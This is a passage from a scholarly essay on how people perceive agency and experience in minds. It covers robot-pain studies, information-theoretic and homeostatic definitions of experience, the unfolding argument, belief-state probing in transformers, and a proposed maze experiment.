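| Did the student see red? | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| Did the robot see red? | 5.15 | 3.48 |
| Did the student feel pain? | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Philosophers tended to say that the robot could neither see nor feel pain, while non-philosophers tended to say that it could see but not feel pain. Ordinary people therefore seem to think that a being can see without feeling pain, so if perceived experience includes pain, it involves more than being able to see.

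Sytsma and Machery suggested that people were responding to **valence**, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Pain has valence and seeing red usually doesn't. To test this, they asked 177 students about smells. Ratings for the robot averaged 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, 4.11 for banana and 4.15 for vomit. Isoamyl acetate is the chemical that largely gives bananas their smell, so people were apparently more willing to say that the robot smelled it when they didn't know whether it was pleasant. But the type of smell had no significant effect when the robot and the student were analyzed together, and Reuter notes that Sytsma had given up the valence account by 2012.

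According to *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018), the most prominent objection is that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience or merely using light to tell red from other colors, and a robot can do the latter without feeling anything. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) therefore asked whether the robot *experienced* red, and got about the same average. This reply is less convincing than it looks, because Sytsma and Machery had argued in the original paper that "experience" means something different in ordinary English. People use it for significant events, such as meeting a bear in the woods.

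Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave participants alternatives to saying that the robot "saw green", such as "detected green" and "identified the green box", and let them choose any statements that seemed right. Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 for the student. But Sytsma points out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only half chose "detected green" for the student, who had obviously detected it. In Sytsma's own version, with 90 people and a blue box, 42% said that the robot saw blue. When Sytsma changed the wording to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, slightly more than half of those asked about the robot agreed.

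When people have other words available, they therefore seem roughly divided about whether the robot sees, but they agree much more that it doesn't feel pain. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also argues that experiments with robots have limits, and that ordinary people do have a concept of felt experience, though a more physical one than philosophers have. Reuter notes that when researchers ask about dreaming or vivid imagination, people group these more closely with feelings such as pain. A dreamer gets almost no visual information about the world, so sensory access would miss the kind of seeing that people most readily count as experience.

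### Information about one's own body

One repair is to add sensors for hunger, injury, temperature and so on. The agent model already allows for this, but if we simply add bodily information to everything else, God still gets the highest score. We have to count only the information that a target receives about its own body, *B*:

$$I(B;O)$$

A God without a body has no bodily states to tell apart, so it scores zero. A baby gets a substantial score because signals from its body carry a good deal of information about whether it is hungry, cold or hurt. This version also predicts that people will see more experience in gods with bodies. Willard and McNamara note that many Hindus feed, bathe and clothe their gods, which makes these gods a useful test of that prediction.

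Explaining pain in terms of bodily information fits how many people think about it. When Reuter and Sytsma (2020) described a wounded soldier who feels no pain until the battle is over, about 70% of participants said that the soldier had pain during the battle but didn't feel it. In an earlier study, 65% accepted that a woman who felt a pain in her ankle might have hallucinated it. These participants treated feeling pain like perception, in which a person can miss something real or seem to perceive something that isn't there. Other researchers have found that answers depend heavily on context, so this probably isn't the only way people think about pain.

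An observation function can represent the soldier directly. Suppose that injury and no injury are equally likely. A reliable pain signal then gives the soldier one bit of information about injury. If battle blocks the signal half the time and the soldier can't tell when, the information falls by more than half, to 0.31 bits, because a soldier who feels no pain may still be injured.

The repair doesn't reintroduce agency, since it needs no plans or memory. But it still misses pride, embarrassment and most kinds of joy, which aren't reports about the body. It can also score a phone above a creature. A phone that measures its battery from 0 to 100% can get up to 6.7 bits about its own condition, while a creature that only knows whether it is hungry gets one bit. We can exclude the phone if the observer doesn't think it has beliefs, but many people will say that a phone knows its battery is low.

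### Needs

The phone's battery reading doesn't seem to matter to the phone. Under a second repair, a signal therefore counts only if it indicates a departure from a condition that the target needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) formalize such needs in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Their theory is about how animals learn, and they don't offer it as a definition of experience.

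They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as its blood sugar and temperature. Each quantity has a setpoint, *h*\*, which is its ideal value. The animal's **drive** is a measure of how far it is from all its setpoints:

$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n}$$

The numbers *m* and *n* control how steeply drive rises as the animal gets further away. If something changes the internal state by *K*, its reward is the reduction in drive:

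$$r = D(H)-D(H+K)$$

For example, take *m* = 2 and *n* = 4, so that when only one quantity is away from its setpoint, drive is the square of its distance from that setpoint. A meal adds one unit of energy. For an animal four units short of energy, drive falls from 16 to 9, so the reward is 7. For an animal two units short, the reward is 3. If the animal is at its setpoint, the reward is −1, because the meal takes it past the setpoint. Thirst also reduces the reward from food. If the animal is four units short of both energy and water, the same meal gives a reward of 4.3 instead of 7.

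Reward in this theory isn't a separate goal that someone has to write into the model. Suppose an animal eventually reaches its setpoints and values each later reward less by a factor γ, which is below 1. Its total reward is then

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\dots = D_0-(1-\gamma)(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots)$$

The animal's starting drive, *D*₀, is fixed, so maximizing reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of its later drives. If γ were 1, the total reward would be *D*₀ whether the animal recovered quickly or only after starving for a week.

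We can define experience as the amount of information the target's signals carry about its drive, *I*(*D*; *O*). Suppose a creature can be too cold, comfortable or too hot, with equal probability, and can always tell which. It gets 1.58 bits about its body. If being too cold and being too hot are equally bad, it gets only 0.92 bits about its drive, because the measure treats them as the same. This is a drawback, since heat and cold feel different even when they are equally unpleasant. The measure also ignores intensity, so an alarm for slight thirst could count as much as one for a severe burn.

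The sensory part of the definition is still necessary. In an experiment by McFarland that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Water satisfied their thirst by either route, so meeting a need wasn't enough to make pecking rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much good something will do them. The estimate can be wrong, which may be why animals like saccharin even though it has no calories.

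This repair captures hunger, desire and much of pleasure. Keramati and Gutkin model needs such as food, water and warmth, so pain requires an extension, but we could treat injury as a quantity with a setpoint of zero. The repair also explains why people might grant a robot sight but not pain. Seeing a red box does not affect any need, and participants may have thought that the robot detected the shock without being worse off. But this is close to the valence account that Sytsma abandoned, so it needs better evidence than the original experiment with smells.

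Fear also requires anticipation, since a frightened animal expects its condition to get worse. Keramati and Gutkin describe rats that received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which shows that they had been preparing for the injection. Such anticipation requires memory, which belongs to agency, because the animal must have learned what the cue means.

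If we measure a signal's value by how much it helps the target reduce its drive, a clever animal will get more value from the same hunger pang than a helpless baby, and experience will depend on planning. Measuring what the signal indicates avoids this. Carruthers examines a similar dispute in *On Valence*. On the view Carruthers favors, valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal, and the representation can be accurate even if the animal can't act on it. On the other view, valence is a command, meaning "more of this" or "less of this", whose purpose is to change what the animal does.

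A definition based on needs alone would include some unlikely targets. A company needs income to survive and monitors it closely, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Restricting needs to the target's own body excludes the company but not the vacuum cleaner. We could also require that the target could die if the need goes unmet, which would fit the evidence that people consider a target's physical makeup. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rewards with no matching bodily need, such as social rewards and novelty, so the definition still leaves out pride and embarrassment.

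### Appraising events against goals

Many emotions depend on how an event compares with what someone wanted or expected, a comparison psychologists call **appraisal**. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses appraisal to model how observers predict other people's emotions, which makes it directly relevant to perceived experience.

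*A Generative Model of People's Intuitive Theory of Emotions* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of the model, applied to a televised game with high stakes. Two players each decide once, in public, whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Like the food-truck model, this model first uses inverse planning, in this case to infer how much a player cares about money, fairness and reputation. It then uses these motives to predict how the player would react to what happened. Houlihan and colleagues report that the model captures observers' intuitions about the players' emotions well.

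A simplified game shows what appraisal adds. Suppose two players split $10,000 if both share, and a player who shares gets nothing if the other steals. Alex shares and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will too, so Alex expects $4,000 on average. Sam, playing someone else, also shares but puts the chance at 20%, so Sam expects $1,000. Alex's opponent steals, and Sam's opponent shares.

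| Player | Expected | Received | Difference | Information from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | $4,000 | $0 | −$4,000 | 2.32 bits |
| Sam | $1,000 | $5,000 | +$4,000 | 2.32 bits |

Both results had a probability of 20%, so each player gains the same amount of information. Information measures how surprising a result is but not whether it is welcome, so it doesn't capture the difference between Alex, who is upset, and Sam, who is delighted.

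Appraisal can account for embarrassment once it includes reputation. A player who steals on television may enjoy the money and still be embarrassed, because the audience now thinks less of them. Appraisal can also account for pride, joy at good news and rage at a betrayal. It doesn't account for plain hunger and pain, which a person can feel without having a goal or expectation in mind.

Appraisal brings a lot of agency back into the definition, since the target must have goals, remember what it expected and, for embarrassment, have beliefs about what other people think. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because pride and embarrassment loaded almost equally on agency and experience in the Mind Survey.

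But appraisal can't define experience on its own, because companies and God would both get high scores. A company can compare its profits with its targets, and many believers think that God is pleased or angry at what people do.

| What the definition adds | What it captures | What it misses | Does it bring agency back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for the body | Hunger, pain | Joy, pride, embarrassment | No |
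| Bodily needs | Hunger, desire, pleasure, and pain if injury counts | Pride, embarrassment, most joy | Only for fear and other anticipation |
| Appraisal against goals | Joy, pride, embarrassment, rage | Hunger, pain | Yes |

None of these revised definitions captures personality, which isn't a feeling. Consciousness is also hard to capture, because the survey described it partly as being aware of things, and the original sensory definition covers that better than any of the revisions.

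The best option is to define experience as the information a target gets about its own bodily needs, and leave appraisal out. Agency and experience could then jointly predict ratings of pride and embarrassment. If experience included appraisal, it would overlap with agency, and it would be hard to explain how a baby could have so much experience and so little agency.

### Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory

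The physicist Giulio Ruffini's theory concerns what a system experiences, not what observers think it experiences. The primer Kolmogorov Theory proposes that an agent has "structured experience" to the extent that it has access to models that compress the data it receives. A model is a program that can reproduce the data, and the ideal model is the shortest such program, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

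Ruffini's example is the number π. Its first billion digits look random, but a short program can generate them all. Someone who has found that program has understood the digits and doesn't have to record them one by one.

The richness of experience then depends on how compressive the model is, how much of the agent's input and output it covers, and how well its predictions match the data. Measuring sensory access instead can give very different results. A television showing random static delivers far more information than one showing a still picture of a face, but static has no pattern to model, so in Ruffini's theory it adds little structure to experience.

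Feeling good or bad comes from a separate part of the agent, which turns the state of its model into a single number, called valence. A third part plans actions. An emotion combines all three parts, which determine what it is about, how good or bad it feels, and how urgently it prompts action. In *Reality as simplicity*, Ruffini (2009) had already linked pain to the bodily needs that modeling helps an animal meet. So even a theory that bases experience on models needs something besides the model to explain pain.

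Compression would work badly as a definition of *perceived* experience. A five-month-old baby presumably has much cruder models of the world than an adult, yet people think babies feel a great deal. The complexity view also counts compressive models as part of agency, so the dimensions of agency and experience would partly merge. Finally, the theory applies equally to transistors, neurons and rules on paper, whereas people seem to care what a being is made of when they decide whether it can feel.

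These aren't objections to the theory as an account of real experience. Ruffini proposes to test it by measuring people's models and comparing the results with their reports of their own experience.

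## Measuring complexity and sensory access

The maze creatures' senses and memories are easy to quantify because we chose them. For a real frog or a language model, researchers have to estimate these quantities from its behavior or internals. The estimates show what a well-informed observer could conclude, which may differ from what ordinary observers believe. Some pairs of agent models are not identifiable, meaning that no one can tell them apart using the available evidence.

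### Lower bounds from behavior

What the forgetful creature sees does not affect its turns. It guesses, as the blind creature does, so the two stay tied no matter how many runs an observer watches.

Behavior can still show that a target senses at least a certain amount. Let *S* be the side with the food, *O* everything the creature senses before it turns, and *A* the turn. If the food can affect the turn only through what the creature senses, then

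$$I(S;A)\le I(S;O)$$

This is the **data-processing inequality**. It holds because *A* adds no information about *S* once *O* is known, so *O* and *A* together provide *I*(*S*; *O*) about *S*. That total also equals *I*(*S*; *A*) plus whatever *O* adds once *A* is known, which can't be negative.

Both the remembering creature and the forgetful creature sense one full bit about the food. The remembering creature is right 95% of the time, so its turns carry 0.71 bits about the food, while the forgetful creature's turns carry none. If a creature always turns away from the food, its turns also carry one bit, so the calculation works even if the researcher doesn't know what the target wants.

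The bound applies to all the senses together, so it can't show whether a creature saw the light or smelled the food.

Estimates also depend on the number of runs. If a creature is right on 95 runs out of 100, its true success rate is probably between 89% and 98% (a 95% confidence interval). Assuming it makes mistakes equally often on both sides, its turns carry between 0.49 and 0.85 bits. With 19 correct runs out of 20, the range is 0.21 to 0.93 bits. Small samples also make guessers look informed, because a chance excess of either successes or failures counts as information. A guesser's turns appear to carry about 0.08 bits on average over ten runs, but less than 0.01 over 100.

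The same reasoning gives a lower bound on memory. The light is out of view by the time the creature turns, so a creature that relies on the light needs at least two memory states to do better than chance. In the maze with eight arms, a creature with *m* memory states can be right at most *m*/8 of the time. Seven states allow 87.5%, so a creature that is right 95% of the time needs at least eight. But the memory can be outside the creature. For example, the creature could walk along the left wall after seeing a light on the left, and then turn toward whichever wall it is touching.

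### Changing the maze

Researchers who can change the maze learn much more than those who only watch. The table shows how often each creature's first turn leads to the food, assuming every creature that can see a light heads for it.

| Creature | Ordinary runs | Light moved to the wrong side | Light visible from the junction | Direct way to the food blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
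| Forgetful | 50% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Remembering | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Planning | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Blind, but smells the food | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the last column, a barrier blocks the arm with the food, but a back passage leads to the food from the other arm. The planning creature knows about both the barrier and the passage and takes the longer route. The remembering creature turns toward the side it has stored and runs into the barrier.

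No two rows are the same, so the four conditions together separate all five creatures. Moving the light breaks the link between the light and the food, which shows whether the creature relies on sight or smell. A light at the junction lets the forgetful creature use what it sees. If the forgetful and blind creatures were equally likely at first, five correct turns there make the forgetful one about 25 times as likely as the blind one. In the blocked maze, a single correct turn multiplies the odds of planning over remembering by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

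Failure is harder to interpret because a creature that ignores a light at the junction may be blind, or it may see the light and not care. The best result is therefore a lower bound on sensory access, however many tasks researchers try. The blocked maze also has to be new to the creature. After a few runs, the remembering creature could learn to turn away from the light whenever there is a barrier, and then look like a planner.

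Response times can help show whether a creature is planning. Suppose it considers every route through a series of two-way forks and spends a hundredth of a second on each route. It needs 0.08 seconds for three forks and 2.56 seconds for eight, whereas a stored response takes the same time for both. A planner that works backward from the goal would slow down much less, so the pattern of pauses also gives some evidence about the planning method. But a pause can have other causes, such as daydreaming, and a designer can make a machine pause when it isn't planning.

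### Lookup tables

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that no set of behavioral tests can establish that something is intelligent. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far and sends its next line. It could pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. On this view, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior.

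A maze creature could have a table too. If the maze has *k* passages that can each be open or blocked, and the light can be on either side, the table needs 2 × 2^*k* entries. Ten passages require 2,048 entries, and 30 require more than two billion. A planner needs only a map and a way to search it. A creature that copes with many unfamiliar arrangements is therefore probably planning, because the alternative is an enormous table that someone or something must have filled in. This is strong evidence but not proof, and response times can't prove it either, since the table could list a delay for each entry.

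Block's machine has only one of the two parts of agency. It has a huge number of memory states that guide its behavior, since what it types next can depend on everything typed so far, but it does no planning. Someone who chats with it would presumably see a great deal of agency in it, but might see much less after learning how it works.

### Separating goals from planning ability

Even a complete record of behavior doesn't separate what a target wants from how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner takes any reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to find the pair that produced it:

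$$p(R)=\pi$$

Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The remembering creature's turns, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Food | Well |
| To avoid food | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | It follows the remembered light regardless of what it wants |
| To follow the remembered light | It does whatever is most rewarding at once |

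Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in every reasonable programming language, preferring the simplest description fails to rule out the strange ones. Given any pair, a short program can work out the policy, and another can turn that policy into a description like the third or fourth, so these descriptions are never much longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so wanting food and planning well is about as simple as avoiding food and planning badly.

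They also argue, less formally, that the description people would find reasonable is longer than the strange ones because it must specify human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description would have to include such differences.

This is a serious problem for measuring agency, because the same turns are compatible with excellent planning, terrible planning and no planning. MEG's rule that a goal can't be the target's own actions excludes the last description in the table, but not the one in which the creature is trying to avoid food. People would still dismiss that description. Because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further "normative assumptions".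 A definition of *perceived* agency can use these assumptions as long as researchers state them. The blocked maze example already used one by assuming that the creature wants the food.

### The unfolding argument

A network's behavior also reveals little about its wiring. A recurrent neural network has loops that let activity circulate, while a feedforward network passes signals in one direction only. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues point out that any recurrent network can be converted, or "unfolded," into a feedforward network that turns the same inputs into the same outputs, to any desired accuracy. The feedforward version often needs many more neurons.

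Their targets are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, both of which hold that feedforward systems are never conscious. The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on people's reports of what they experience.
2. Every recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
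3. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking at their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

If an unfolded brain would give the same reports as an ordinary one, proponents of these theories must either accept that it is conscious, which contradicts the theories, or deny it without any possible evidence. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theories are either false or outside science. The argument doesn't affect theories that define consciousness by what a system does, because unfolding preserves function.

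Some critics reject the fourth premise. If brain activity can count as evidence, researchers can tell the two systems apart and the argument fails. According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, the dispute partly depends on how finely one describes a system's function, since a finer description could include differences that the argument ignores. *Time consciousness* objects that unfolding treats time as a series of separate moments, with an input at one and an output at another. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable. People's reports of their experience would then be untrustworthy, yet the theory bases its axioms on those reports.

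Measuring memory doesn't require settling this dispute, because researchers can look inside a target without assuming anything about consciousness. But unfolding shows which measures depend on wiring. Suppose a recurrent creature uses one looped unit to remember which side a light was on as it moves 80 steps down a corridor. An unfolded version could copy that information through 80 layers of one unit each. It has 80 times as many units, but both creatures have two possible memory states at the junction, one for each side. Counting memory states is therefore better than counting units or loops.

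### Why the shortest description can't be computed

Looking inside a target can show whether it uses a table, a loop or a search. But even a complete wiring diagram isn't enough to determine the length of the target's shortest description, because no program can calculate that length for every possible model.

Suppose a program could compute the length of any model's shortest description. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all possible models in order and prints the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. This second program would need far fewer than a million bits. But it would also be a description of the model it prints, which contradicts that model having no description of a million bits or fewer.

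Researchers can show that a model has a short description by writing one, but they generally can't prove that no shorter one exists. The creature with a million random responses seems to need a description of about a million bits. If its responses matched the binary digits of π, starting at some distant point, a few lines would describe them, and researchers might never notice. Practical substitutes, such as the size of a compressed file, therefore give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

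These limits still depend on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could even design a language in which the single character "0" describes a favorite model.

The limits also depend on the level of detail. Hallgren compares choosing an agent model to a physicist's choice between kinetic theory, which describes the motion of molecules, and thermodynamics, which uses quantities such as temperature. The level that matters for perceived agency is what a mouse knows and wants, and a description at that level is much shorter than a description of every neuron in the mouse.

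### Belief states inside neural networks

The easiest measure of an artificial neural network's size is its parameter count, the number of adjustable weights, but this is a poor guide to how much complexity the network uses. A large network may use most of its weights for something simple, just as a creature may use only two of its 100 memory states. A better approach is to work out what information an ideal predictor would have to track, then look for it in the numbers inside the network, all of which researchers can record.

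Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, took this approach with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by simple machines with hidden states. One of their illustrations is a machine that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who starts without knowing where the machine is in its cycle can work out the following:

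| Digits seen so far | What an ideal observer believes | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The random digit is next | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next, with equal probability | 50% | 75% |

The two belief states give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. One might therefore expect a network trained only to predict the next digit to ignore the difference.

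To test whether networks keep such differences, Shai and colleagues used a linear probe, a regression that estimates the ideal belief state from the network's internal activity. In one experiment, the machine had three hidden states, and the ideal beliefs formed an intricate fractal in two dimensions. The probe recovered the same fractal from the network's 64-dimensional activity. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the sequences, the fractal disappeared. In another experiment, many belief states shared the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (*R*² = 0.31).

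The fractal also affects whether to measure complexity in memory states or dimensions. It contains infinitely many possible beliefs, so counting memory states would give an infinite score, but the beliefs fit in only two dimensions.

The 2024 experiments involved machines with only three to five hidden states. They did not test whether the networks used these beliefs or explain how a transformer updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a text, changes the ideal procedure for updating beliefs in predictable ways.

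In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions a network uses. They combined the outputs of five independent processes into single symbols, so nothing in the data directly showed that there were five. Tracking every combination of the processes' states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. A network with 120 dimensions used about 10. A network with 480, which had room for all the combinations and about 16 times as many weights per layer, gave similar results. The larger network would have seemed far more complex if measured by parameter count, even though both had learned much the same thing.

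*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that large language models use belief states. The researchers gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden processes, each using only two or three different letters. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In each combination of model and process, the best probe reached an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief inside a model with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief, often about as well as an unmodified model's predictions fit the true one. Inserting a random belief did not move predictions toward the target.

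Measuring behavior alone would have underestimated these models. In most cases, a simple readout from a middle layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, since some of the information the model had computed never reached its output. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that part of each belief is just a prediction of the next letter, and that it is unclear whether the rest affects later predictions.

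The evidence from natural language is weaker, because nobody knows what the hidden states are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode beliefs, and chose 13 candidates. In five of them, the combined features predicted the next word better than any single feature did. None of the three randomly assembled groups passed this test in the listed results, although a caption mentions one that did. Only one candidate, which seems to track grammatical person, also had promising results when Levinson intervened on it. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

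Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to ordinary text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged the model in one of eight directions, moving between neighboring directions on a ring. A probe of a new network trained on this text reached an *R*² of 0.49. Probe scores mean little without a control, which in this case was a network trained on text with the same eight directions but random jumps between them. The control scored 0.41, so most of the original score came from recognizing the current direction, and only about 0.08 came from having learned the ring.

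The level of detail also matters inside networks, and a coarser view can be more complex. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the actions of two interacting agents. The networks represented their beliefs about each agent separately, and the researchers could change one without the other. In a further experiment, an ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when it saw both agents' actions but about 22 when it saw only one agent's, because it could no longer track the agents separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one agent's actions were hidden, 27 on average compared with 16.

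Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of data can be described as two agents responding to each other. The data alone therefore don't determine how many agents there are or where the boundaries between them lie. They also warn that their method of counting dimensions can't count features that a network stores in overlapping directions.

### Where a language model's senses end

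A language model lacks the natural boundary that skin and sense organs give an animal between what it senses and what it stores. The model produces each new token, a word or piece of a word, from its context. This is the input text, which may include a user's question, documents and the model's own earlier replies. Hallgren notes that cognitive scientists disagree about whether these models have real memory or merely keep a context.

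| Boundary | What the model senses | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Newest token | One token | Earlier tokens in the context |
| Whole context | Everything in the context | Nothing from the conversation |
| Model and its tools | Whatever a search engine or camera can reach | The context |

Suppose we tell a language model that a light is on the left, describe 80 steps along a corridor, and ask which way to turn. If we count only the newest token as the model's sensory input, it has to remember one bit to answer correctly, and that bit counts toward agency. If we count the whole context, the light's position is still part of the input, so the model doesn't need memory and the bit counts toward experience instead.

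These definitions work best with the boundary at the newest token, because an agent model separates the present signal from what the target carries forward. A token from a 50,000-token vocabulary can carry at most 15.6 bits. The model's own replies also become part of the context, but they shouldn't count as new information about the world because, by the data-processing inequality, rereading them can't add to the information the model already had from its training and the earlier text.

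Perceived experience depends on where the observer believes the system's boundary lies. Someone who thinks a chatbot is watching through the webcam attributes much more sensory access to it than it has. If experience is defined as information about bodily needs, a language model scores zero with any of these boundaries, unless the observer thinks it has a body.

### What to report

A researcher measuring a target could follow five steps:

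1. **Set the boundary.** State what counts as part of the target, which states of the world are possible and how likely each one is.
2. **Give a range for sensory access.** The lower end is the most information that the target's behavior has shown in any task. The upper end is the most that its senses could deliver.
3. **Report memory and planning separately.** For memory, give the number of states that affect action and how long they last. For planning, say which unfamiliar situations the target has handled and which goal the calculation assumes.
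4. **Name the level and the units.** Repeat the measurement at a coarser or finer level to see how much the answer changes. Inside a network, report the probe's score next to a control's, and test whether changing the representation changes the output.
5. **Separate two kinds of uncertainty.** More runs will narrow a confidence interval, but they won't separate models that make the same predictions in every condition tested.

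Suppose a creature has made 95 correct turns in 100 ordinary runs of the maze, and the researcher knows nothing else about it.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Information sensed about the food | Between 0.49 bits (the lower end of the 95% interval) and 1 bit |
| Memory | At least two states if it relies on the light, possibly none if it smells the food |
| Planning | Unknown, because no passage was blocked |
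| Models still tied | Remembering, planning, and smelling the food |

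## Checking the definitions against people's ratings

If the proposed definitions are right, people should rate a creature with a better memory higher on agency but the same on experience, and one with better eyes higher on experience but the same on agency. No study has tested this by calculating how much a target remembers, plans and senses, and comparing those quantities with people's ratings of both its agency and experience.

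Most researchers have instead tested whether people can detect what a target perceives, thinks or represents, as in the experiments with Alice and Alex and in Burger and Jara-Ettinger's videos. Detecting a capacity doesn't necessarily change how people rate the target. For example, drivers know that a parking meter tracks how much they have paid, but few would say it has self-control.

Flat agency ratings don't count against the definition if viewers never noticed the creature's memory. A good test therefore has to measure what people noticed as well as how they rated the creature.

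Showing that an ability has no effect on ratings also requires a large sample, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. Researchers could decide beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations is too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If each person rates one creature and half the creatures have the ability, the 95% interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate with 100 people, and about 0.1 with 1,600.

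### Eight creatures in a maze

Suppose researchers animate eight creatures in a T-shaped maze, all drawn as the same plain disc. Every creature can feel the floor and walls. The creatures differ in whether they can see and hear, whether they have a memory, and whether they can plan, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each creature makes 24 short runs:

- **Senses (four runs).** When the creature reaches the junction, a light or a bell shows which arm has the food. A creature that sees and hears gets all four right, and the others guess and get two right.
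- **Memory (four runs).** A bump on the floor near the start shows which arm has the food. Every creature can feel the bump, but only those with a memory can use it at the junction. They get all four right, and the others get two right.
- **Planning (four runs).** A groove at the junction points to the food. In two of the runs, a barrier closes that arm, and the creature can reach the food only by a back passage from the other arm. A planning creature gets all four right. The others follow the groove every time and get two right.
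- **Luck (12 runs).** A gate opens or stays shut whichever way the creature turns.

The luck runs even out the creatures' results, because Kryven and colleagues found that people also judge minds by results. A creature with no abilities succeeds in six of the first 12 runs, and each ability adds two successes. If the gate opens nine times for the creature with no abilities, and two fewer times for each ability, every creature gets the food in 15 of its 24 runs.

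Blackwell's ordering ranks a creature with sight and hearing above one that only feels, so the researchers don't have to decide how much a light is worth compared with a bell. The memory runs require one bit of memory, and the planning runs require the creature to look beyond its next turn.

Each person would watch one creature, rate it on the Mind Survey's 18 capacities, plus seeing and hearing, and then say what they thought it could sense, remember and plan. With 1,600 people, each creature would get 200 sets of ratings.

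Some of these ratings would be almost worthless as evidence. Memory and planning are two of the seven agency capacities, so someone who has just watched a creature remember will rate its memory higher, which again shows only that they detected it. The definition gets stronger support if people also rate the creature higher on self-control, thought or morality, which the animation never showed. Likewise, adding sight supports the definition only if it raises ratings of hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, not just of seeing.

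### What each account predicts

The table compares the definitions with three rival explanations. "Experience" here means the 11 capacities on the experience side of the original survey, and excludes seeing and hearing.

| Account | Adding memory or planning | Adding sight and hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and sensory access | Agency rises | Experience rises |
| Complexity and bodily needs | Agency rises | Neither rises |
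| Goal-directedness, for agency only | Agency rises | Agency rises |
| One general dimension | Both rise | Both rise |
| Biological category | Neither rises | Neither rises |
| Human likeness | Both rise if the creature seems more human | Both rise if the creature seems more human |

If giving a creature sight and hearing raises its ratings for seeing and hearing but not for hunger or pain, sensory access is the wrong definition of perceived experience. If viewers notice a creature's memory and planning but their agency ratings don't change, complexity is the wrong definition of perceived agency. If sight raises agency ratings as much as memory does, viewers may be responding to how closely the creature's choices follow the food, which is what goal-directedness measures.

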